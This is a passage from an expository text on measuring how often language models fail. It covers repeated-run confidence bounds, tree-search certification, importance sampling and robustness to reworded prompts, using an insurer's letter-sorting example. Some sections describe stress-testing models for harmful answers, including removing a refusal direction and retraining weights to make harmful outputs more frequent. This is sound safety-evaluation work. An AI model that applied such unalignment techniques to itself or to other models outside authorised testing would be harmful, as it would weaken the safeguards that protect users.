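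Tools add to the problem because they bring in information from outside the prompt. Suppose the model can look up policy numbers in a customer database, and the tester uses a copy filled with invented customers. The first prompt is the same in the test and in use, but the database returns different text, so the next prompt is different. From then on, the model may have clues that it is being tested. The tester can replay responses recorded from the live database, but that checks only the path the model took during the recording.

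Sometimes the insurer can restore a finite list by restricting what passes between steps. If the second prompt contains only a standard letter and one of the 12 labels, there are $40 \times 12 = 480$ possible second prompts, and the tester can run them all. The program sends any other output to a clerk. The restriction loses any useful detail that a free-text summary would have contained.

### Templates

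Many prompts come from a template with slots that a program fills in. With five slots and 20 possible values for each, there are

$$20^5 = 3{,}200{,}000$$

prompts. At 1,000 tokens each, running them all once through Claude Fable 5.2 costs $25,600, excluding output. Judging the answers is the harder part. If a clerk takes 30 seconds over each, the job takes almost 27,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work, so exhaustive checking is realistic only if a program can judge the answers. A sixth slot with 20 values brings the total to 64 million prompts and $512,000. If the extra slot instead holds the date, a single year has more than a billion possible prompts.

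Removing slots is usually better than testing every value. If the customer's name and title are irrelevant to the category, the program can replace them with fixed placeholders before the letter reaches the model. This leaves three of the five slots and 8,000 prompts, which cost $64 to run. Replacing the name and title is safer than leaving them in and assuming that they make no difference, because the model never receives them.

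Testers can also choose prompts that cover every pair of slot values, which takes at least 400 prompts for the five-slot template. This may find many faults, but it leaves the other 3.2 million or so prompts unchecked. Relying on the model for those prompts means assuming that no failure depends on three or more slots at once.

### Storing the answers instead

Once someone has checked the answer to every prompt on the list, the insurer could save the answers in a table and look them up instead of running the model. The table would give the same answer to a prompt every time and wouldn't change when the supplier updates the model. It would also be small, at about 106 megabytes for 3.2 million prompts if it stores a 32-byte hash and a one-byte label for each.

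This objection is right for the forty standard letters, because the two clerks who worked out the correct labels have already made the table, and a live model would only add a chance of error.

A model is more useful when answers take a long time to write but little time to check. It could draft thousands of replies or short programs for the table, and clerks or automated tests could approve each one before it is added. If the checks are sound, the model's reliability affects how many drafts the insurer throws away, not how many wrong answers reach customers. The insurer must update the table when a correct answer changes. If an answer depends on something that changes every day, such as an account balance, the prompt should include that information, and it is then no longer on a fixed list.

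The model can also answer prompts that aren't in the table. The insurer's program can look up each letter by its hash and use the stored label if it finds one, as it will for the forty standard letters. It can send the other two million letters, which are free text, to the model.

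## Bounding the chance of failure on one prompt

Sampled answers vary from run to run, so one correct answer to a standard letter is weak evidence that the model will answer it correctly again. The tester needs an upper bound on the probability that the model fails on that letter.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much we can miss by checking only one answer to a prompt. They took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse, such as one for a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their bank details. They sent each request to each of five models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A judging model classified the answers as harmful or not.

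| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rises from five requests to about 230. That model and Qwen2.5-7B also score level on the greedy test but differ by ten percentage points on the longer test.

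With this many answers per request, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never answered harmfully would still have a flagged answer for 63% of the requests. False alarms probably don't explain most of the 74.0%, because the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. They could explain most of it only if the judge were much worse at grading Llama's answers than Olmo's.

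Single runs also mislead when failures are common. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared models' decisions to refuse or comply across repeated runs of the same prompts, and found that one run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. The flip rate, or how often the decision changes between runs, averaged 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0.

### When every run is correct

Suppose a letter has failure probability $p$ and the tester runs it $n$ times. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is $(1-p)^n$. The chance that 300 runs are all correct is about 1 in 430 for a letter that fails 2% of the time, and about 1 in 20 for one that fails 1% of the time.

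A tester who sees a clean record can rule out every value of $p$ that would have made it less than 5% likely. The limit is the value at which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A single correct run gives a limit of 95%, which is nearly useless. Ten correct runs give 26%, 300 give about 1% and 3,000 give about 0.1%. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, 300 runs of one letter cost $2.40, excluding output charges. A limit of one in a million would take three million runs and cost $24,000.

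The limit is a 95% confidence bound, which means that if testers used this procedure on many letters, the limit would be too low for at most 5% of them. The probability that this particular letter's chance of failure is below the limit may not be 95%, because it depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

The calculation assumes that each run is a fresh draw from the distribution the insurer will use. Running a deterministic system 300 times with the same random seed gives the same result 300 times. The same happens if software saves the first answer and returns it each time.

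The tester should also fix the number of runs in advance and count every attempt. Suppose the insurer rewords its instruction after each failure and starts again. If every version fails 1% of the time, about one version in 20 will pass all 300 runs by luck.

Finally, a clean record means only that the oracle flagged nothing. If the oracle catches 90% of failures, the limit applies only to the failures it would catch. To cover all failures, the tester has to divide the limit by 0.9, which raises a limit of 1% to about 1.1%.

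### All forty letters together

With 300 clean runs for each letter, the insurer may want a limit that holds for all forty at once. If every letter failed slightly more than 1% of the time, about two of the forty would still pass all 300 runs by luck. If the insurer kept the letters that passed and sent the rest to clerks, the limit would be wrong for both letters it kept.

To be 95% confident in all forty limits, the insurer can divide the permitted 5% error equally among them, leaving 0.05/40 = 0.00125 for each. The limit for a letter with 300 clean runs becomes

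$$1 - 0.00125^{1/300} = 2.2\%$$

The 12,000 runs cost $96. Getting every limit back down to 1% takes 666 runs per letter and $213.

The insurer can avoid this correction by deciding beforehand to use the model only if all forty letters pass every run. If any letter fails more than 1% of the time, the list then has less than a 5% chance of passing. If the list passes, the 1% limit holds for every letter on it.

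### When some runs fail

Two failures in 300 runs suggest a failure probability of 0.67%, but a somewhat better or much worse letter could easily give the same result. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, gives a lower limit $\underline{p}$ and an upper limit $\bar{p}$ for any number of failures. If a letter has failure probability $p$, the chance of exactly $k$ failures in $n$ runs is

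$$b(k, p) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ runs fail. For a tester who sees $x$ failures, the limits solve

$$b(x, \underline{p}) + \dots + b(n, \underline{p}) = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad b(0, \bar{p}) + \dots + b(x, \bar{p}) = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The first sum is the chance of $x$ or more failures, and the second is the chance of $x$ or fewer. At the upper limit, a result as good as the one observed would therefore have a chance of only 2.5%. For two failures in 300 runs, the interval goes from 0.08% to 2.4%.

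If $x$ is zero, the second sum is $(1-\bar{p})^n$, and the upper limit is $1-0.025^{1/n}$, or about $3.7/n$. Nazeri and colleagues use this form. For 300 runs it gives 1.2%, because half the permitted 5% error goes to the lower limit. A tester who only wants an upper limit can use the full 5%, which gives 1%.

Intervals for rare failures stay wide relative to the estimate even after many samples. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1% and an interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. This uncertainty matters for a later comparison, in which Angell and colleagues judge a faster method against estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples.

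### Adding up the probabilities of answers

Counting uses only the model's text and ignores the probabilities the model computes. An assessor who can read those probabilities can total them separately for correct and wrong answers. Wadhwa and colleagues do this with their BEAVER software, whose bounds hold with certainty for the given oracle, model weights and decoding settings.

BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers. It starts with the empty answer, which has probability 1, and then repeats these steps:

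1. It picks the most probable item that it has not yet resolved, whether that is a partial or a finished answer.
2. If the answer is unfinished, the software runs the model once and adds a branch for each possible next token. The probability of a branch is the probability of the partial answer times that of the new token.
3. If the answer is finished, the oracle marks it as correct or wrong.

The lower bound on the chance of a correct answer is the total probability of the answers marked correct. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those marked wrong, since all the unresolved answers could be correct.

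This example uses a change-of-address letter and assumes, for simplicity, that no label has more than two tokens and that the model always stops after a complete label. The model's first run gives "Change" a probability of 0.92, "Complaint" 0.06 and all other first tokens combined 0.02. Extending "Change" gives "Change of address" a probability of 0.90 and leaves 0.02 for other continuations of "Change".

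| Step | Correct | Wrong | Unresolved | Bounds on a correct label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Extend the empty answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Extend "Change" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Check "Change of address" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Check "Complaint" | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 to 0.94 |

After two runs of the model, the letter's failure probability must be between 6% and 10%. Getting an interval that narrow by counting would take hundreds of complete answers and would still give only 95% confidence. Because there are only 12 labels, the insurer could skip the search and calculate the probability of the correct label directly. The tree is more useful when many different answers would be acceptable.

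The user chooses a tolerance, and BEAVER stops when every unresolved partial answer has a probability at or below it. BEAVER extends the most probable partial answer first, which reaches any tolerance in the fewest runs of the model. An answer can only become less probable as it gets longer, so any method of this kind must extend every partial answer whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends no others.

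The tolerance limits each unresolved item separately, so their total probability can still be large. Wadhwa and colleagues give a small example in which a model writes a command to list files and the oracle rejects dangerous commands. With a tolerance of 0.08, the software stops after eight runs of the model with bounds of 0.58 and 0.91. Each unresolved item has a probability of at most 0.08, but together they account for a third of the total probability.

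### How well the tree search works

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used three tasks, with 300 prompts for each:

- In the privacy task, the model saw five names with their email addresses, followed by a sixth name. An answer failed if it contained any of 3,294 addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron.
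- In the coding task, the model continued a C or C++ program just before a line that a benchmark had labelled insecure. A rule-based detector judged the continuation.
- In the toxicity task, the model completed a sentence, and an automatic classifier judged the result.

All the prompts began with instructions designed to provoke bad answers. The software certified a prompt as risky if it could prove that the chance of a failing answer was more than 10%, and as safe if it could prove that the chance was 10% or less. Otherwise it left the prompt undecided.

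The researchers compared BEAVER with a sampling method, allowing both the same maximum number of model runs. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with 4.4 times fewer runs. For Gemma-3-12B alone, it certified 281 of the 300 prompts as risky, while sampling certified 52. On coding, BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many risky prompts with 1.5 times fewer runs. On privacy, where a few answers hold most of the probability, the two methods classified the prompts almost identically, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

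The sampling method in this comparison also had to produce bounds that hold with certainty. It computed them by adding up the probabilities of the distinct answers it had drawn, so drawing the same answer again did not tighten them. Counting toxic answers and computing a Clopper–Pearson interval would have done much better on toxicity. If a prompt gets a toxic answer 70% of the time, seven toxic answers in a sample of ten put the lower limit at 35%, well above the 10% threshold. Ten answers of 32 tokens take 320 runs of the model, while BEAVER averaged 595 on Gemma-3-12B. BEAVER's advantage here is that it provides certainty instead of 95% confidence.

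The answers in these tests were very short, at most 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other two tasks. Longer answers are harder because they can take many more forms, each with a tiny probability. On coding, Wadhwa and colleagues reduced the tolerance for one model from 0.01 to 0.0001. This raised the average number of runs per prompt from 219 to 6,126 and narrowed the average gap between the bounds from 0.39 to 0.15, but 99 of the 300 prompts were still unresolved.

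For models that write out their reasoning, the researchers sampled pieces of reasoning and computed bounds only for the answer that followed each one. With one such model, seven of ten toxicity prompts were risky after some pieces of reasoning and safe after others, so a bound for one piece of reasoning doesn't bound the prompt's overall failure probability.

Even good behaviour can be hard to certify, because a model can word a refusal in so many ways. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxicity prompt in 301 cases, but BEAVER could certify the answer that followed as safe in only one of them.

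The main results apply to sampling at temperature 1, and other settings produce different distributions. When the researchers reran the coding task on Qwen3-4B with a temperature of 0.7 and a restricted choice of tokens, the classification of 142 of the 300 prompts changed, and open prompts fell from 144 to nine. An insurer should therefore compute its bounds for the settings it deploys. Even two runs with identical settings disagreed on three to six of the 300 prompts, because the server returned slightly different probabilities. The proof covers the arithmetic done with those probabilities, but not rounding differences between the test and later use.

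### A proven minimum for harmful answers

Nazeri and colleagues also add up probabilities in a tree, but they look only for harmful answers. The total probability of the harmful answers found so far is a proven lower bound on the chance of harm, however much of the tree remains unexplored. This bound can show that a prompt is dangerous, but not that it is safe.

The method uses the model's activations to find harmful answers quickly. The researchers collected 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with harm. The search favours partial answers that are probable and whose activations are close to that direction. If the direction is badly chosen, the search finds less, but the bound remains valid. The oracle must be able to judge partial answers, and a harmful partial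 answer must stay harmful whatever is added to it.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive, and the oracle checked each answer for any of three chemical names. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so its Clopper–Pearson interval ran from zero to 5.2%. The tree search proved that the chance of a harmful answer was at least $4.25 \times 10^{-7}$, about one in 2.4 million. This refutes the claim that the model never names these chemicals, but the true chance could still lie anywhere in a range spanning five orders of magnitude.

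Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of this method on 50 prompts per task for two models. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 8 prompts as risky for one model and 47 for the other, while the other method certified 6 and 20. On coding, BEAVER certified 19 and 18, and the other method certified 12 and 13. A prompt counted as risky if its chance of failure was above 10%, but Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer harm.

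### Sampling from a worse model

If harmful answers are too rare to count, an assessor can sample from an altered model that gives them more often and then correct for the alteration. This is importance sampling. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under the original model and $Q(y \mid x)$ its probability under the altered one. The assessor draws $k$ answers from the altered model and calculates

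$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

where $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the oracle judges the answer to be a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it once in five. Each occurrence then counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure. In 500 samples the assessor would expect to see it 100 times, and the estimate would be 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which is correct. Ordinary sampling would probably have found nothing in 500 attempts.

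Angell and colleagues compare the original model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusing. They make the altered model by partly removing this direction from the activations while the model runs. They can also blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after a certain number of tokens. They choose the combination of settings using a tenth of the requests, then apply it to all of them.

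The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They could check this only on requests for which ordinary sampling had found at least one harmful answer. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$, which is far too small to confirm by ordinary sampling.

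### Why a good estimate may not be a bound

Importance sampling is unbiased, so the average of its estimates approaches the true value over many repeats. But a single estimate can still be badly wrong if the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) calls this under-coverage.

Suppose the original model has two bad answers, each with a probability of one in 10,000. The altered model gives the first a fifth of the time but the second only once in a million. With 500 samples, the assessor will almost certainly see only the first and estimate 0.0001, half the true value. The second answer will turn up in about one in 2,000 such tests. Its weight is 0.0001/0.000001 = 100, which raises the estimate to about 20%.

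Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts. In the notation used here,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{p^2}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

where $r$ is the share of the altered model's answers that are failures. The term $\chi^2$ measures how far the mixture of failures from the altered model differs from the original mixture, and it is zero if the two match. In the example with one bad answer, the brackets come to 4, compared with about 10,000 for ordinary counting. In the example with two, they come to about 250,000, which is 50 times worse than counting, even though the altered model fails just as often.

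The assessor cannot detect this from the sample, because the neglected answers are the least likely to appear in it. Usually, all 100 failures have the same weight and the estimate looks very stable. Yang and colleagues point out that observed weights are not enough to establish coverage of unseen failures.

Their own method trains the altered model by making small changes to the original's weights. The training rewards a signal related to the failure and penalises departures from the original model's probabilities. They tested it on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For simple events rarer than one in ten million, such as the appearance of particular tokens, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95%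 of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That may be accurate enough to decide whether a risk is closer to one in a million or one in a billion, but the error was measured on test events and could be larger for a new event.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not alter the model. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy the partial answers that look likely to fail and drop some of the others. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 partial answers look likely to fail and each of the 1,000 has a weight of 0.001. The method might continue 500 copies of those 10, each with a weight of 0.00002, and 500 of the rest, each with a weight of 0.00198. The two groups keep their original total weights of 0.01 and 0.99, so the final estimate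 is unbiased. Activations help to group the partial answers early, when the text gives little sign of what will follow.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with Angell and colleagues' method on a small story-writing model, giving each 14,336 samples. A million ordinary samples had given an estimated chance of a toxic story of 1.24 in 100,000. Over 40 repeats, Angell's method averaged 1.67 in 100,000, and three versions of the new method that used activations averaged between 1.19 and 1.29. But the estimate from ordinary samples is based on only about 13 toxic stories, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000 and contains all these averages.

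For Angell's method and those three versions of the new method, the standard deviation of the estimates across repeats was larger than their average. Angell's method gave an estimate of zero in 10.9% of repeats, and the three versions did so in between 2.9% and 8.8%. An assessor who runs such a test once and gets zero therefore cannot conclude that the failure probability is zero, or even that it is below one in 100,000.

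### What each method requires

If the insurer uses GPT-6 Astra, which returns only text, the only method it can use is counting failures. It could apply the other methods to an open-weight model on its own servers, but the results would not carry over to GPT-6 Astra. Every method in the table applies to a single prompt, so estimating a failure rate for the free-text post also requires a sample of letters.

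| Method | Access it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs with a Clopper–Pearson interval | Text only | Upper and lower limits with stated confidence, such as 95% |
| BEAVER (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Next-token probabilities after any partial answer | Proven upper and lower bounds |
| Harm-guided tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Next-token probabilities and activations | Proven lower bound on harm, no upper bound |
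| Importance sampling with altered activations (Angell and colleagues) | Weights, to alter activations and compare probabilities | Estimate |
| Importance sampling with altered weights (Yang and colleagues) | Weights, with the ability to train them | Estimate |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial answers, and activations for the best results | Estimate |

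## How far a result carries over to a reworded prompt

Suppose a customer retypes one of the insurer's forty standard letters, the one that reports a change of address, but leaves out a comma, misspells a word and writes "moved house" instead of "changed my address". A clerk would treat the two letters as the same, but the insurer's program finds no match in its log and sends the retyped letter to the model. The model had handled the original letter 300 times without a failure, which put the failure probability for that letter below about 1%. How much can the insurer infer from those runs about the retyped letter?

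A result on one prompt does not logically guarantee anything about a reworded version. The model's input-output map gives each string its own distribution, and no rule requires strings with the same meaning to share one. Ordinary software can enforce such a rule. Zhao gives the example of a calculator that ignores spaces, so adding a space to "17+25" cannot change the result. With a language model, the insurer has to measure how well results carry over.

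### Local robustness

Zhao's measure is local probabilistic robustness, or local robustness for short. The tester takes one request $d$, such as this change of address, and describes the ways in which customers might write it. Each version $x$ gets a weight $K(x \mid d)$ for how often customers would use it, and the weights add up to 1. If $p(x)$ is the failure probability on version $x$, local robustness is

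$$R(d) = \sum_{x} K(x \mid d)\,\bigl(1 - p(x)\bigr)$$

Local robustness is the chance of a correct answer when both the wording and the model's answer are drawn at random. Suppose 90% of retyped letters differ only in punctuation, and the model gets these wrong 1% of the time. The other 10% contain misspellings, and the model gets these wrong 10% of the time. Local robustness is then 98.1%. If half the letters contained misspellings, it would be 94.5%, even with the same model and the same failure probability for each kind of letter.

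The weights are often uncertain, so Zhao suggests taking the lowest value over a justified range of weights. If the insurer knows only that between 5% and 30% of retyped letters contain misspellings, it can claim 96.3%.

To estimate local robustness, the tester draws versions of the prompt at random according to their weights, runs each once and counts the failures. The bounds for a single prompt still apply, so if all 300 answers are correct, local robustness is at least 99% with 95% confidence. Each of the 300 runs needs a separately drawn version. If 5% of versions always fail, a sample of ten versions, each run 30 times, has a 60% chance of including none of them. For 300 versions run once each, that chance is about one in five million.

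### Which rewrites to include

How far a result carries over depends heavily on what counts as a rewrite. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
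|---|---:|---:|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Extra characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These figures overstate the effect of a typical change because each comes from the worst change of its type. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Even so, customers who retype letters make typos, and an insurer that tested Claude Opus 4.5 only on fluent paraphrases would have missed most of the problem. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's rewording may make a question easier by standardising its language.

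Having a model write out its reasoning only partly protects it against changes in wording. On Claude Opus 4.5, written reasoning reduced the average loss from three kinds of word-level change from 2.79 to 2.38 points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 42% to 90%, but typos lowered that to 70%.

A tester can also search for the rewrites that cause the most failures. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that expose factual errors. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on any one paraphrase, but still failed noticeably often on the worst of several. Angell and colleagues likewise found that ordinary rewrites can shift the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. Such a search finds faults well, but its failure rate is weak evidence of how often the model will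 fail for ordinary customers, who are not trying to cause errors.

### Formatting and altered mathematics problems

Concern about wording grew after Sclar and colleagues studied prompt formatting in 2023. They changed details such as capital letters, spaces and separators in prompts that contained a few worked examples. Zhao reports that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. The result shows how large the effect can be, but not how often users encounter formats that lower accuracy.

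In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, which turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated new versions. According to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), simple alterations such as an inserted clause or new values could cut accuracy by more than 60%. New values usually change the correct answer, so those versions test whether the model can apply the method again, which is more than local robustness requires. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) instead rewords the same 100 problems and keeps each answer fixed.

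Models show the same weakness on harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of frontier models losing accuracy on olympiad problems after changes such as renaming variables or adding irrelevant information. One possible cause is that a model saw the original problem in training, which would inflate its score on that wording. This is less likely to affect the insurer's letters if they have never been public.

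### Stable scores and unstable answers

Some of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions under 12 templates that varied the instruction and the answer format. With a common method that scores the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judging model read the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, the rule-based scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, and its results were similar to the judging model's.

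A model's average score can stay stable across rewordings even when its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, and the figure was 52% for a set of difficult science questions. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the total stayed about the same.

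Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found a similar pattern when they reworded the questions themselves. They tested 13 models with deterministic decoding and used two automatic filters to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 got 94.0% right in the original wording and 89.7% on average across wordings. For 15% of the problems, it was right in some wordings and wrong in others.

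Faulty paraphrases could explain part of that. Human checks of about 1,250 pairs gave 92–98% agreement that the two questions had the same meaning, and the remaining 2–8% is about as large as GPT-4.1's fall in accuracy. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged. Their figures for factual questions also need care, because a switch from a wrong answer to no answer counts as a change. Qwen-3 1.7B answered only 1.1% of one set correctly, yet its result on the original wording differed from its most common result across wordings for 21.8% of the questions. Nearly all of those differences must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

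In the Qwen 3 family, larger models were more consistent, and written reasoning also helped, though neither eliminated inconsistency. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse stored memories, found little change in most failure rates when it paraphrased 50 samples. GPT-5.2's failure rate stayed at 52% on one test, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell from 36% to 34% on another. These rates are totals, so they could stay steady even if some samples began to fail and others stopped failing.

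A stricter measure counts a task as passed only if the model succeeds on every version. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, wrote nine related prompts for each of 541 tasks, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but all ten versions of only 78.4% of the tasks. A model that sometimes fails has more chances to fail on ten prompts than on one. If GPT-5's failures had been independent, with a 4.1% chance on each prompt, it would have passed all ten only 66% of the time. Six of the nine new prompts also added a requirement or altered the task, so the 78.4% doesn't measure the effect of rewording alone.

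### Separating wording, chance and grading

Two graded answers can differ because the wording changed, because the model sampled a different answer or because the oracle made a mistake. Let $p_i$ be the failure probability on rewrite $i$, and let $s$ and $f$ be the oracle's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. If a verdict $Y$ is 1 for a flagged answer and 0 otherwise, and the oracle's errors do not depend on the wording, the variance of the verdicts is

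$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{(s-f)^2\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{(s-f)^2\,\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p_i\,s(1-s)+(1-p_i)f(1-f)]}_{\text{grading}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over rewrites. Suppose nine in ten rewrites of a letter fail 1% of the time and the tenth fails 40% of the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

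| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wording | 0.0108 | 21.4% |
| Chance | 0.0261 | 51.4% |
| Grading | 0.0138 | 27.2% |
| Total | 0.0507 | 100% |

A tester who ran each rewrite once and attributed every difference to the wording would overstate the wording's effect almost fivefold, because chance and grading also contribute. Running each rewrite ten times and comparing the share of flagged answers reduces those two contributions to a tenth, and the tester can estimate and subtract what remains. To separate chance from grading, people have to label some of the answers.

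Repetition doesn't help if the oracle's mistakes depend on the wording. The scoring method that Hua and colleagues criticised penalised the same templates every time, so its errors looked like an effect of wording.

If the aim is only to estimate local robustness, running more rewrites is better than running each rewrite more times. In this example, 300 rewrites run once each give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points on the share of flagged answers, while 30 rewrites run ten times each give 2.2 points.

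Romanou and colleagues split the variation in correct answers into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. The versions accounted for more than a quarter of the variation for the commercial models and about half for most of the open-weight ones. They ran each version once, so they treat these figures as upper limits on the effect of wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) suggests running the unchanged prompt repeatedly and checking whether the supposed effect exceeds the variation between those runs.

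*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that scored a robot's progress from images and a written instruction. Rewording the instruction changed the scores much more than repeating the same call did. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 over ten identical calls, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases.

Grading can affect a result more than prompt wording or chance does. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of judging model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in a safety test, while prompt wording and temperature had negligible effects on their own. By contrast, *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a fixed panel of three judges and found that sampling new answers caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as repeating the grading. The insurer therefore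 needs to measure how much each source contributes to the variance with its own letters and judge.

### Where people expect a model to succeed

People rarely do these calculations before they trust a model. Instead, they see it handle one task and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 such guesses for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

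For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's estimates of whether it would answer the other correctly. When people did revise their estimates, they could be badly wrong. In one case, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position Claire was playing after players on a football team had swapped positions. This made people more confident that it would correctly answer an almost identical question about Alice's position, which it got wrong.

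Vafa and colleagues then compared people's predicted expectations with the answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, expectations fitted GPT-4 best. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, expectations fitted GPT-4 worst, although the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. People come to rely on a model that usually succeeds, so its remaining errors tend to occur where they expect none.

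*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people carried their opinion of an AI from one task to the next. It is less clear that errors on easy tasks make people rely on an AI less. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people relied on a tool about as much whether it failed at easy tasks or hard ones.

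More recent models still fail at tasks that look easy. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) increased the size of a problem until the model made its first mistake. GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of whole numbers up to 126, almost 16,000 pairs, but then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. It was also wrong about whether 11000 contains an odd or even number of ones. The error-free range depended on how the question was worded. For the older Qwen2.5-14B, the range for multiplication ended anywhere from 26 to 43 across five wordings, and Sato advises using the lowest figure when safety matters.

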